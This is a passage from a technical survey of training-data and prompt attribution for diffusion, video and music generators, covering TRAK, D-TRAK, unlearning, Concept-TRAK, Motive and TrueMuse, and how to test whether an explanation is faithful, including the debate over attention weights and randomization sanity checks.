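4. Multiplying the shift by $g_V$, the gradient of the number to explain, gives the estimated effect:

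$$\Delta_i\approx\frac1N\,g_V^{T}H^{-1}g_i.$$

A model with one parameter shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose the model fits a single number to the examples 1, 2 and 6, with half the squared error as the loss. Training gives the mean, 3. The gradient for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3 and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that removing this example shifts the parameter by −3/3 = −1. The true shift is −1.5, from 3 to the mean of 1 and 2. With 1,000 examples instead of three, the estimate would be off by 0.1%.

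A neural network's loss, however, has many local minima, training usually stops before reaching one, and inverting the Hessian is numerically unstable. Even the small image model that Zheng and colleagues used, with 35.7 million parameters, would have a Hessian with about $1.3\times10^{15}$ entries.

### TRAK: the same estimate from compressed gradients

TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced for classifiers in 2023, makes the calculation affordable by shrinking the gradients. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix $P$, which turns millions of numbers into a few thousand while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. With $\phi(x)$ for the compressed gradient of $x$ and $\Phi$ for the table of all compressed training gradients, one per row, the score of training example $x_i$ is

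$$\tau(x,x_i)=\phi(x)^{T}(\Phi^{T}\Phi)^{-1}\phi(x_i).$$

The small matrix $\Phi^T\Phi$ takes the place of the Hessian. (The full method also averages over several models and adds weights, which drop out when the number to explain is the training loss itself.)

The inverse $(\Phi^T\Phi)^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions that many training examples share. Suppose the compressed gradients of three photographs are (2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), and that of the generated picture is (1, 1). Plain dot products give scores of 2, 2 and 1. Here $\Phi^T\Phi$ has 8 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so TRAK gives 0.25, 0.25 and 1. The third photograph ranks first under TRAK because no other photograph's gradient points in the same direction.

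### Diffusion adds noise to the gradients

A diffusion model's loss depends on the noise level and the particular noise drawn, so an attribution method has to average the gradient over many noise levels and noise samples.

To test the resulting scores, Zheng and colleagues retrained models on many random subsets of the data, with three models per subset to reduce the effect of chance. For each subset, they summed the attribution scores of its images to predict the retrained models' loss on a given picture. If three subsets have totals of 8, 4 and 1, the measured losses should follow the corresponding order. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the predictions and the measured losses, usually reported as a percentage.

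On CIFAR-2, a dataset of small photographs in two classes, TRAK's LDS for generated images was 5.1 with 10 noise levels, 12.1 with 100 and 15.5 with 1,000. Each noise level requires another backward pass for every training image, so using 1,000 levels takes a hundred times as many passes as using 10.

Gradient size also varies with noise level. Tong Xie and colleagues showed in 2024 that a training example can look influential merely because it fits the noise levels with the largest gradients. They scaled the gradients to a common length to reduce this bias. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) instead attributes the partly denoised picture at each step separately, which can show when in the process a training image mattered.

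### A loss that should not work, and does

The obvious gradient to use in TRAK is that of the training loss, $\|\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon\|^2$, which compares the network's estimate $\epsilon_\theta$ with the noise $\epsilon$ actually added. Zheng and colleagues found by accident that the gradients of other functions work better. Their method, D-TRAK, uses $\|\epsilon_\theta\|^2$, the squared size of the estimate, even though this function doesn't compare the estimate with the added noise and models aren't trained to reduce it.

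The table gives the LDS on generated images with 100 noise levels. ArtBench is a collection of paintings, used here to fine-tune Stable Diffusion. CLIP similarity compares the images without using the generator.

| Training data | CLIP similarity | Similarity of raw gradients | TRAK | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 15.9 | 25.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 10.3 | 16.1 |
| ArtBench-2 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 20.0 | 26.5 |
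| ArtBench-5 | 6.6 | 8.2 | 19.5 | 23.9 |

D-TRAK scored highest in every test, and with only 10 noise levels it still beat TRAK with 100. Part of its advantage is that it needs less computation. On ArtBench-2, TRAK reached comparable scores with 1,000 noise levels and its best checkpoint, the saved stage of training at which it scored highest. Finding that checkpoint requires computing the attributions many times.

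A second test removed the 1,000 highest-scoring training images, retrained the model, and generated 60 pictures again from the same seeds. A lower CLIP similarity between the old and new pictures means the removed images had more influence. The median similarity on ArtBench-2 was 0.840 for TRAK and 0.769 for D-TRAK. On CIFAR-2, it was 0.943 for TRAK and 0.881 for D-TRAK.

The two gradients are

$$\nabla_\theta\|\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon\|^2=2(\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon)^{T}\nabla_\theta\epsilon_\theta,\qquad \nabla_\theta\|\epsilon_\theta\|^2=2\,\epsilon_\theta^{T}\nabla_\theta\epsilon_\theta.$$

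Both gradients contain $\nabla_\theta\epsilon_\theta$, which describes how the estimate responds to each parameter, and they differ only in what multiplies it. If the noise at some pixel is 1.0 and the network estimates 0.9, the multiplier is −0.2 for the training loss and 1.8 for D-TRAK. For a well-trained network, the usual gradient therefore depends on small leftover errors, which are largely random. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the other losses keep more of the information in $\nabla_\theta\epsilon_\theta$. They also tried blends of the two multipliers, and the training loss did worst. Scores improved even when the blend approached the added noise alone, without the network's estimate.

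D-TRAK was introduced without a full explanation of why it outperforms a method with a stronger derivation. Its success shows that a derivation is poor evidence that an attribution score is right, so scores still need to be tested by retraining the model. D-TRAK's best result in the table corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.27, though chance differences between training runs would keep even a perfect method below 1.

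*Diffusion Attribution Score* (DAS, 2024) uses theory to derive a score based on changes in the model's predictions instead of its loss. It reports a higher LDS than earlier methods on CIFAR, CelebA and ArtBench.

### Making the model forget the picture

Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, make the model forget the generated dog and then check which training photographs it performs worse on. This takes one round of forgetting, whereas making the model forget each training photograph and checking the generated dog each time would take one round per photograph.

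Simply raising the loss on the generated picture $\hat z$ would also damage everything else the model knows. They therefore penalize changes to parameters that matter for the training data, as measured by a matrix $F$ called the Fisher information. Each update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{N}F^{-1}\nabla L(\hat z,\theta),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the step size. The score of training example $z$ is the rise in its loss:

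$$\tau(\hat z,z)=L(z,\theta_{\text{after}})-L(z,\theta_{\text{before}}).$$

If forgetting the retriever raises the loss on one dog photograph from 0.20 to 0.26 and on a photograph of a bus from 0.20 to 0.201, the dog photograph scores 0.06 and the bus photograph scores 0.001.

With a single small step, this is nearly the same as an influence function. The change in the loss on $z$ is then about $\frac{\alpha}{N}\nabla L(z)^TF^{-1}\nabla L(\hat z)$, which is the earlier formula with $F$ in place of $H$. The methods separate when the step is larger or when there are several, because unlearning measures the new losses and doesn't extrapolate them from gradients. Its price is a pass over the whole training set for each generated picture. At the 10 to 20 noise levels that Wang and colleagues use, 100,000 training images take one to two million evaluations. (The feature search from the same group,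 which the opening section described, avoids most of this work.)

They change only the weights that compute keys and values in the cross-attention layers, because this improved the results. The prompt influences the image through these weights, so the method may be better at finding the training examples that taught the model what "dog" means than those that taught it the texture of wet stone, though no experiment has tested this.

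Wang and colleagues' evaluation is unusually thorough. For each generated picture and each method, they removed the $K$ highest-ranked images from a collection of about 100,000 captioned photographs and trained a new model from scratch. They then measured how much worse the new model represented the picture and how much its output from the same noise had changed. The second measure relies on a finding from *The Journey, Not the Destination* that two diffusion models trained separately on the same data produce nearly the same image from the same noise. A large change after removal is therefore probably due to the missing images. They report that unlearning beat the earlier methods in this test. In their examples, it also found buses in the same pose as the generated bus.

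### Attributing one concept

A generated picture usually combines things the model learned from different training examples. For a pencil drawing of Pikachu, TRAK tends to return other pencil drawings, but the character's owner would want to find the pictures of Pikachu. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) attributes a single concept by changing what the gradient measures.

Their method makes two noise estimates, one with the full prompt $c$ ("pencil drawing of Pikachu") and one with a prompt $c_-$ that lacks the concept ("pencil drawing"). The difference points toward the concept. The concept loss asks how the parameters would have to change to push the estimate further that way, so its gradient is proportional to

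$$-\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_-)\big)^{T}\nabla_\theta\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c).$$

Concept-TRAK follows the same pattern as TRAK and D-TRAK with a different multiplier. TRAK multiplies by the error, D-TRAK by the estimate, and Concept-TRAK by the change that the concept's words make. Kong and colleagues used the same change to draw their maps of a word's information, so prompt attribution and training-data attribution can both use it.

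For each training image, Concept-TRAK computes a matching gradient that would push the model toward producing that image. It then combines the two gradients as an influence function does. Users can query a concept in general or as it appears in one picture. In an example with a bulldog-like dog, the second type of query returned pictures of similar dogs.

To test it, Park and colleagues trained a small model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then asked for a red triangle. A training image counts as correct for shape if it is a triangle, and for color if it is red. The table shows the share of correct images among the top ten for each attribution.

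| Method | Shape | Color | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-TRAK | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| DAS | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| D-TRAK | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| TRAK | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The older methods could not have done much better. They produce one list for the whole picture, and no training image is both red and a triangle, so no single list can average above 0.50. A second test used photographs of faces, and the training set had no smiling men with glasses. Each training image could therefore match at most two of the three concepts, which limits a single list to 0.67. DAS scored 0.67, and Concept-TRAK scored 0.97. These results are a good reason to ask about one concept at a time, but they don't show that the older methods estimate influence badly.

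They also don't show that Concept-TRAK estimates it well, because a program that sorted the training images by color would get a perfect score for "red" without using any information about the model.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on shapes and scored methods in the same way. Their own method compares how the network's internal values respond to a concept in the generated picture and in each training image during denoising. About 92% of its top ten training images had the correct shape. D-TRAK, which had found only triangles in Park's version, found triangles 1% of the time. Details of the setup apparently affect which half of the picture a whole-image method responds to.

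The third test of Concept-TRAK used the Attribution by Customization benchmark, in which Stable Diffusion learns a new concept from a few example pictures and the method has to find them among 100,000 other images. In a trial on 48 samples, TRAK's top ten results included 4% of the examples. The new losses for the concept and the training images raised this to 34%. Replacing random noise with noise recovered from each training image gave 56%, and scaling the gradients from all steps to the same length gave 96%. Most of the improvement came from these last two changes, which made the gradients steadier.

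The original benchmark teaches the model a concept by training the vector of a new word and adjusting the model's weights, but Park and colleagues trained only the vector and kept the weights frozen. The example pictures therefore never affected the weights whose gradients Concept-TRAK compares. A high score shows that Concept-TRAK can find pictures of the right concept, which is weaker evidence than a retraining test would give.

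### Which clips teach a model to move?

Attribution to whole video clips has a similar problem. If a model generates a video of a ball rolling across a lawn, a training clip of a motionless lawn may produce a very similar gradient, because grass fills most of the frame. *Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Motive, a method that gives moving regions more weight.

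A tracking program first measures how far each pixel moves between frames. Motive scales these distances so that they run from 0 to 1 within each clip, and shrinks them to the resolution of the latent. The result is a weight $W$ for every position $j$ in every latent frame $f$. The motion loss is the usual squared error $\ell$ multiplied by this weight and averaged over all positions:

$$L_{\text{mot}}=\frac1F\,\mathrm{mean}_{f,j}\big[W(f,j)\,\ell(f,j)\big],$$

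where $F$ is the number of frames. Suppose the lawn contributes an error of 0.4 and the ball 0.2. Without weights, the lawn makes up two thirds of the loss. With weights of 0.05 and 0.9, the contributions become 0.02 and 0.18, and the ball makes up 90%.

A clip's score is the cosine similarity between its motion gradient and that of a query video. To make this practical for 10,000 clips, Wu and colleagues compute each gradient at one noise level with one shared noise draw, and compress it from 1.4 billion numbers to 512. Rankings from a single noise level correlated at 0.66 with rankings from ten, and compressed gradients correlated at 0.75 with full gradients. Wu and colleagues also leave out the Hessian, which may make the scores less accurate, since similarity of raw gradients did far worse than TRAK in the image experiments above.

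Clip length was another source of error, and uncorrected scores had a correlation of 0.78 with it. Wu and colleagues divide each gradient by the number of frames, but that cannot change a cosine similarity, which does not depend on a vector's magnitude. The improvement must have come from their other step, converting all clips to 81 frames.

They then used the scores to choose training data. The queries were 50 videos showing ten kinds of motion, such as bouncing, rolling and floating. They fine-tuned each model on the 10% of clips that ranked highest across the queries. The table shows the dynamic degree (in percent), a benchmark's measure of how much the generated videos move.

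| Fine-tuning data | Wan 2.1, 1.3B | Wan 2.2, 5B | LTX, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6 | 42.0 | 36.5 |
| All clips | 42.0 | 45.3 | 38.9 |
| Random 10% | 41.3 | 41.6 | 37.8 |
| The 10% with the most motion | 40.1 | 44.9 | 39.6 |
| Motive without motion weights | 43.8 | 43.8 | 41.8 |
| Motive | 47.6 | 48.3 | 45.1 |

Training on the clips Motive selects works better than training on all the clips, and the motion weights account for three to five points of that advantage. Motive doesn't simply pick clips with a lot of motion, since the highest-ranked tenth of one dataset contained only 4% more motion than the lowest-ranked tenth. The paper's abstract also claims smoother motion, but the smoothness score changed by at most 0.1 points in the two Wan models.

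Seventeen people also compared pairs of videos. They preferred Motive's videos to the original model's in 74% of cases, and to those of the model trained on random clips in 59%. They preferred the full version of Motive to the one without motion weights in 47% of cases and the one without weights in 33%, and the rest were ties. So the weights help, though the improvement is less visible than you would expect from the table.

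These experiments are about choosing data, which differs slightly from explaining an output. The query videos came from Google's Veo 3, not from the models under study. Wu and colleagues tested the scores by training on the chosen clips, never by removing them. The results show that a high score predicts which clips will improve motion if the model trains on them, but not where Wan got the motion it could already produce. The training data behind that motion are not available to outside researchers.

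Wu and colleagues list further limits. Averaging over a long clip can hide a few seconds of useful movement, and a moving camera can look like a moving object. The method also doesn't account for guidance, which changes the motion at generation time. Computing the gradients for 10,000 clips takes about 150 hours on one GPU. Each new query then takes less than a minute.

### Music with known sources

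Music has the most developed test set, though its attribution methods are the least developed. In *TRUEMUSE*, Yu and Liu (2026) build a benchmark in which they know some of the training clips that influenced each output. They choose one to six clips that share an attribute, such as an instrument or a musician, and fine-tune a music generator on them with a caption like "a recording of sks musician", where "sks" is a rare string that the model learns to connect with the clips. They then generate new music from prompts such as "a rock song by sks musician", and an attribution method has to find the original clips among 228,000 unrelated ones.

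They did this for 133 attributes with AudioLDM 2, Mustango and Stable Audio Open, which produced 648 fine-tuned models and 95,456 generated pieces. The score is recall at ten, the share of source clips that appear among the ten highest-ranked candidates. Random guessing would score about 0.00004.

TrueMuse ranks only methods that compare sounds. An encoder, a network trained on audio for other purposes, turns every clip into a vector, and the method returns the clips whose vectors are closest to that of the generated piece. The benchmark excludes gradient and unlearning methods, although researchers have tried both on music. Yu and Liu explain that the existing versions have no public code and often depend on particular models and data.

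The best of the four encoders, a public version of the music network MERT, had an average recall of 0.40. A codec built to compress and reconstruct sound reached only 0.13, so the task needs something other than an accurate record of the waveform. Yu and Liu also trained a small extra layer, called a mapper, to bring generated pieces closer to their known sources. This raised the best encoder's score to 0.44.

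What the clips had in common made a large difference. The paper's settings for fine-tuning on one or three clips determine how many times training used each clip.

| Shared attribute | Average recall at ten | Times training used each clip |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | 0.465 | 1,000 |
| Musician | 0.305 | 1,000 |
| Melody | 0.239 | 300 |
| Genre | 0.101 | 1,000 |

Yu and Liu explain the order by abstraction, since an instrument has a recognizable timbre while a genre has no single acoustic feature. That is plausible, but the clips may also have had less influence in the harder cases. Training used each melody clip less than a third as often as the other clips. If a model can already generate jazz, three more jazz recordings may have little influence on its output for the prompt "a guitar performance in sks jazz". In that case, a method that fails to return those recordings is not necessarily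 wrong. Generating the same pieces with the original model would show how much the fine-tuning had changed them, but TrueMuse doesn't use this comparison to set its targets.

Recall also varied by generator, from 0.49 for Stable Audio Open to 0.21 for Mustango and 0.14 for AudioLDM 2. Yu and Liu suspect that Stable Audio Open stays closer to its fine-tuning clips or partly memorizes them. If so, similarity search works best when the model nearly copies those clips.

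Average recall fell from 0.31 with three clips to 0.21 with six. A generated piece can hardly resemble six different tracks by one musician at once, and every track it doesn't resemble counts as a miss. Weaker training doesn't explain the drop, because training used each clip equally often in both cases.

### Four kinds of ground truth

Researchers in each medium check attributions differently, so a recall of 0.40 in music, an LDS of 26 in images and a dynamic degree of 48 in video measure different things.

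| Test | An answer counts as correct if | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining (images) | The output changes after the model trains without the chosen examples | Whether the result holds for models too large to retrain |
| Matching concepts (images) | The chosen image shows the same concept | Whether the image had any effect |
| Data selection (video) | Fine-tuning on the chosen clips improves motion | Which clips caused an existing output |
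| Known sources (music) | The chosen clip belonged to the fine-tuning set | Whether the clip changed this particular output |

Only the retraining tests measure the leave-one-out question or something close to it. They are practical for small models and collections. In video and music, a comparable test would be to fine-tune on a few hundred clips, remove the highest-ranked ones, and fine-tune again. This would cost far less than training from scratch, and Motive's setup already includes most of the necessary steps. (How to test explanations of prompts is the subject of the next section.)

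### Influence and resemblance

An example influenced an output if the output would have been different without it. Similarity search instead measures how much an example looks or sounds like the output, so it can return examples that had no influence. For a generated image of a golden retriever on wet pavement, it may well rank a similar photograph first even if that photograph was taken after training ended.

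The gradient formulas can also lead to this mistake. One can compute a gradient for any picture, and if the model was not trained on that picture, the score describes what training on it would do. Users of these formulas therefore still need a list of the training data, which is secret for most commercial models.

Training examples can also influence an output without closely resembling it. The clips that Motive ranked highest for rolling included rotating planets, which look nothing like the everyday objects in the query videos. If the ranking is right, a search by appearance would have missed these influential clips.

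Researchers disagree about how well a training image's similarity to an output indicates its influence on that output. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, CLIP similarity was a poor predictor of the effects of retraining. But Wang and colleagues write that simply matching image features had outperformed earlier influence estimates for text-to-image models. They also point out that LDS may understate how well feature matching works, because it assumes that the scores of individual images can be added up, which isn't true for feature matching.

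*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that comparing small patches of the images, without using the model, comes close to gradient-based methods. One reason to expect this is that a perfect denoiser that knew only the training images would estimate the clean image as a weighted average of them, with most of the weight on those closest to the noisy input. Closeness to that input would therefore determine each training image's influence. But a real network generalizes, and a method that doesn't use the model would give the same answer for two models trained differently on the same data.

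The difference affects how much contributors would be paid. Suppose a model learned what a retriever looks like from 200 nearly identical photographs of one dog. The leave-one-out effect of each photograph is about zero because the other 199 remain, just as no single word seemed to matter in the prompt about the CEO. Similarity search would give all 200 a high score, so someone could earn more by uploading copies. TRAK falls in between. In the earlier toy example, the two identical photographs scored 0.25 each. A third copy would lower each score to 0.17, keeping the total at 0.5, but whoever owned two of the three would get two thirds of it. Shapley values for whole contributors, which *SurrogateSHAP* estimates, would make duplicates within one person's collection matter less.

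TrueMuse gives some idea of what a royalty scheme based on similarity would get wrong today. For musicians, average recall was 0.31, so about seven in ten of the tracks that Yu and Liu had used for fine-tuning were missing from the top ten, and recordings outside the fine-tuning set filled their places.

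## How can one tell whether an explanation is correct?

TrueMuse can count an attribution as right or wrong because Yu and Liu chose the source clips themselves. For the words of a prompt, the correct attribution is rarely known, so researchers rely on indirect tests, which measure different things.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that papers often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust it for no good reason.

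They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies the model, so one can always find an input where the two disagree. A more useful question is how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. DAAM, for example, might be faithful enough for nouns in Stable Diffusion but not for verbs in Wan.

(Research on image generators often uses "faithfulness" for something else, namely how well a picture follows its prompt. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) is a benchmark of that kind. A picture can follow its prompt perfectly while the explanation of it is wrong.)

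### A perfect outline for a word that did almost nothing

Suppose the prompt is "a surgeon wearing a mask operates on a patient", and the map for "mask" covers the mask exactly. Its intersection over union is 1, the highest possible score. Surgeons in photographs nearly always wear masks, so the model may draw one even when the prompt is only "a surgeon operates on a patient". If, to invent some numbers, masks appear in 97 of 100 pictures with the shorter prompt and 99 of 100 with the original, the word made a difference of two pictures in a hundred.

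If a surgeon's mask stays in the image when "mask" is removed from the caption, a map that credits the mask to "surgeon" and leaves "mask" blank would predict this better than one that credits it to "mask". But a segmentation test would give the first map zero for "mask", so it would rank the worse explanation higher. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, a hospital bed did stay in the image when "bed" was removed from the caption.

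The perfect map may still be right in a narrower sense, because those positions may well have taken information from the vector at "mask".

Tang and colleagues reason that if DAAM is accurate, its maps should align with segmentation labels. Poor overlap is therefore some evidence against a noun's map, but good overlap is much weaker evidence for it, because any good segmentation method will match the labels well. CLIPSeg outlined the named objects better than DAAM did, even though it played no part in generating the images.

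*D-Fusion* (2025) reports that when a requested cat is missing from a picture, the map for "cat" also lacks a clear highlight. This doesn't show whether the missing highlight caused the missing cat or the reverse.

### What people can judge

Human ratings of attribution maps have the same weakness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need an explanation. They also reject comparing explanations with answers written by people, because those answers reflect what the model should have done. The same objection applies to hand-drawn outlines of objects.

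An explanation can help its users without being correct. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although every highlight is random. Attention maps could be useful in the same way. *Diffusion Probe* predicts image quality from early maps, which would help someone discard bad images even if the maps did not reliably show the effect of each word.

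People can, however, judge a model's output rather than the explanation itself. *DifFRACT* (2026) tests hypotheses about learned features inside FLUX by changing those features during generation. In ten experiments, annotators compared a normal and an altered image from the same seed and answered one multiple-choice question, without knowing what had been done. Five of the experiments had three annotators each, whose agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.71 to 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

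The study also chose its hypotheses for being testable, regardless of whether the experiment later succeeded. Otherwise, a paper can end up showing only the cases that worked.

### What removal tests depend on

Removal tests measure an effect on the output, so they come closer to measuring faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two common measures. Comprehensiveness is how much the output changes when the important parts of the input are removed, and sufficiency is how well those parts alone reproduce the output. AudioGenX's two mask tests follow the same logic.

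The result depends on the model that scores the output. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) notes a problem with the evaluation of AttnGAN, a 2018 image generator. The evaluator used the same representation that had aligned images with text during training. A similar risk arises when CLIP is used to score images from Stable Diffusion, which gets its text vectors from CLIP. If CLIP barely distinguishes "a dog chases a man" from "a man chases a dog", the generator may ignore word order and the score may not reflect the error.

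Altering the prompt is another source of error. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful if its scores predict the effects of a stated set of interventions within a stated tolerance, and if the model was trained to handle the altered inputs. Blanking the whole prompt meets the second condition in models trained for classifier-free guidance, but setting one word's vector to zero generally doesn't. Replacing "dog" with "animal" gives an ordinary caption, but the result depends on the replacement chosen.

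Even a successful intervention needs a control to show why it worked. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* examined 100 cases in which FLUX had left out a requested object. It strengthened a signal at the missing object's word and, for comparison, at the word for an object already present. The study reports that the repair worked because it targeted the right word, not just because it improved the picture in general.

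### The dispute over attention

Language researchers were debating whether attention weights are explanations three years before DAAM overlaid such weights on generated images. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied recurrent networks that read a text word by word and then combine the words' vectors with one attention layer. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give different predictions. They found that neither held consistently.

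They compared the weights with the effect of removing each word, using a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement. The correlation averaged 0.34 for movie reviews. For newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it was 0.06 for one class and 0.20 for the other. With a simple encoder that kept each word's vector separate, the correlation was about 0.375 higher on average across the datasets. Image generators that use CLIP or T5 probably show the weaker agreement, because these encoders mix information from the words of a prompt.

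Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while holding the rest of the network fixed. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction, and shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. The main exception was detecting diabetes in medical records. For patients with the disease, different weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

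Suppose, for example, that a score is the weighted sum of three words' values, which are 2, 1 and 0. The weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 give a score of 0.9, and so do the weights 0.45, 0 and 0.55. The second word has the highest weight in the first set and a weight of zero in the second.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a network's attention weights cannot vary freely like this. The network computes them with parameters it learned together with the rest of its parameters, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new attention weights for each text without a model that would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the original one false.

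"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes several tests of whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. One trains the network with uniform attention to see whether it needs the learned weights. Another gives the weights to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation and must use the weights it receives. A further test trains complete adversarial models to make the same predictions with different attention. The table shows the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. SST is a set of single sentences from movie reviews.

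| Dataset | Network, learned attention | Network, uniform attention | Simple model, learned weights | Simple model, uniform weights | Simple model, adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.404 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.932 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.812 | 0.592 |

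On two other datasets of news and newsgroup posts, uniform attention lost less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these from the later tests, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On three of the four remaining datasets, the simple model did much worse when guided by the adversarial weights than by the learned ones. The learned weights therefore contain information about which words matter.

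But the adversarial models did exist, and on IMDb one matched the original's F1 score with clearly different attention, so Jain and Wallace's concern was partly justified. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that this should concern anyone who wants one true explanation from attention. They also trained eight models that differed only in their random seeds, and the attention weights already varied a good deal for records without diabetes.

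Later work still expressed some doubt that attention faithfully explains a model's decisions. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which Serrano and Smith removed words until the model's decision changed. Ranking words by attention combined with its gradient worked better than ranking them by attention alone. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) still calls cross-attention "often unfaithful" in models that take images as input.

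### What each argument implies for generators

Jain and Wallace did not test translation or other tasks with structured outputs, and a picture has far more structure than a yes-or-no prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that alternative attention weights are easiest to find when many words (179 in an average movie review) feed into a single number. In an image generator, thousands of positions each receive a vector, so very different attention maps would have to leave all of these vectors nearly unchanged.

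The Prompt-to-Prompt and restricted-adjective experiments also showed that changing attention changes the picture. In the diffusion transformers that *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes, text can affect the image only through cross-attention. The objection that attention can change without affecting the output is therefore much weaker here. One could test how much weaker it is by searching adversarially for different attention maps that preserve the picture.

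The other objection, that attention agrees poorly with the effects of removing words, still applies, since Kong and colleagues' deletion test found weak correlations. Editing the attention maps shows that together they help control the picture, but it doesn't show that summing them over heads, layers and steps correctly measures each word's share of the influence. Cole and Grierson write that attention weights indicate how much influence a token has on a region, but this assumes what needs to be shown.

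Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform baseline could be adapted to test the map for a single word, such as "dog". One would give the word its average weight at every position, rescale the other words' weights, and generate again from the same seed. If the dog stayed in the same place, the shape of the word's map would not have determined the dog's position.

### Scrambling the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. They replace a trained model's parameters with random numbers and recompute the heat map. If the heat map looks the same, it can't be explaining what the model learned.

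"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized the weights of image classifiers, first cumulatively from the output layer down to the input, and in a separate experiment one layer at a time. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as explanations of a trained model should. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

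With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been scrambled, but the signs of the values no longer matched the original. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the bird's shape appears whatever the gradients are.

In a second version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a model until it had memorized over 95% of them. Such a model has not learned the real relation between pictures and labels, so an explanation of that relation should differ from the one given for a model trained on the correct labels.

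Failing these tests is more informative than passing them. A program that drew new random dots each time would pass the parameter test but explain nothing. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* shows that uninformative maps can score well. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) finds that the outcome depends on the images. Guided backpropagation also passed when the images were built so that the relevant object was known.

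Coarse maps have the opposite problem. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports that low resolution makes coarse maps, such as Grad-CAM's, look alike before and after scrambling. DAAM also enlarges coarse grids, so a visual comparison could make it look worse than it is.

Searches of arXiv and the web in October 2026 found no randomization test of DAAM, ConceptAttention or any other attribution map from a diffusion model. (*Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) does report such a test for a method it calls DAAM, but that method explains image classifiers and only shares the abbreviation.)

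The test is slightly harder to set up for a generator, because a scrambled generator produces no dog to outline. One could add noise to a finished picture, much as ConceptAttention does with photographs, and pass it through the scrambled copy. Scrambling only the matrices that turn words into keys would be especially informative. The patches of a dog have similar queries, so even a random key may give them similar weights and produce a dog-shaped map. The overlap that remains after scrambling would show how much of a segmentation score comes from the picture rather than the word.

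The test would also have exposed the pooling rule listed for AIBA's main experiment, since scrambling the parameters would leave its constant maps unchanged.

### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Recent faithfulness benchmarks mostly cover models that take images as input and produce text. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses insertion and deletion scores, which measure how the model's support for its answer changes as parts of the input are added or removed in order of importance. On MMStar questions that the model answered correctly, the paper's own method scored 0.603 on insertion (higher is better) and 0.344 on deletion (lower is better), compared with 0.541 and 0.429 for attention rollout. The paper also tests wrong answers separately, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that an explanation should work for errors too.

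*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) adds up the model's scores for the words it generated. It also reports results for only the "sensitive" words, whose scores change by more than 0.2 when the whole image is masked. This keeps words that don't depend on the image from diluting the result.

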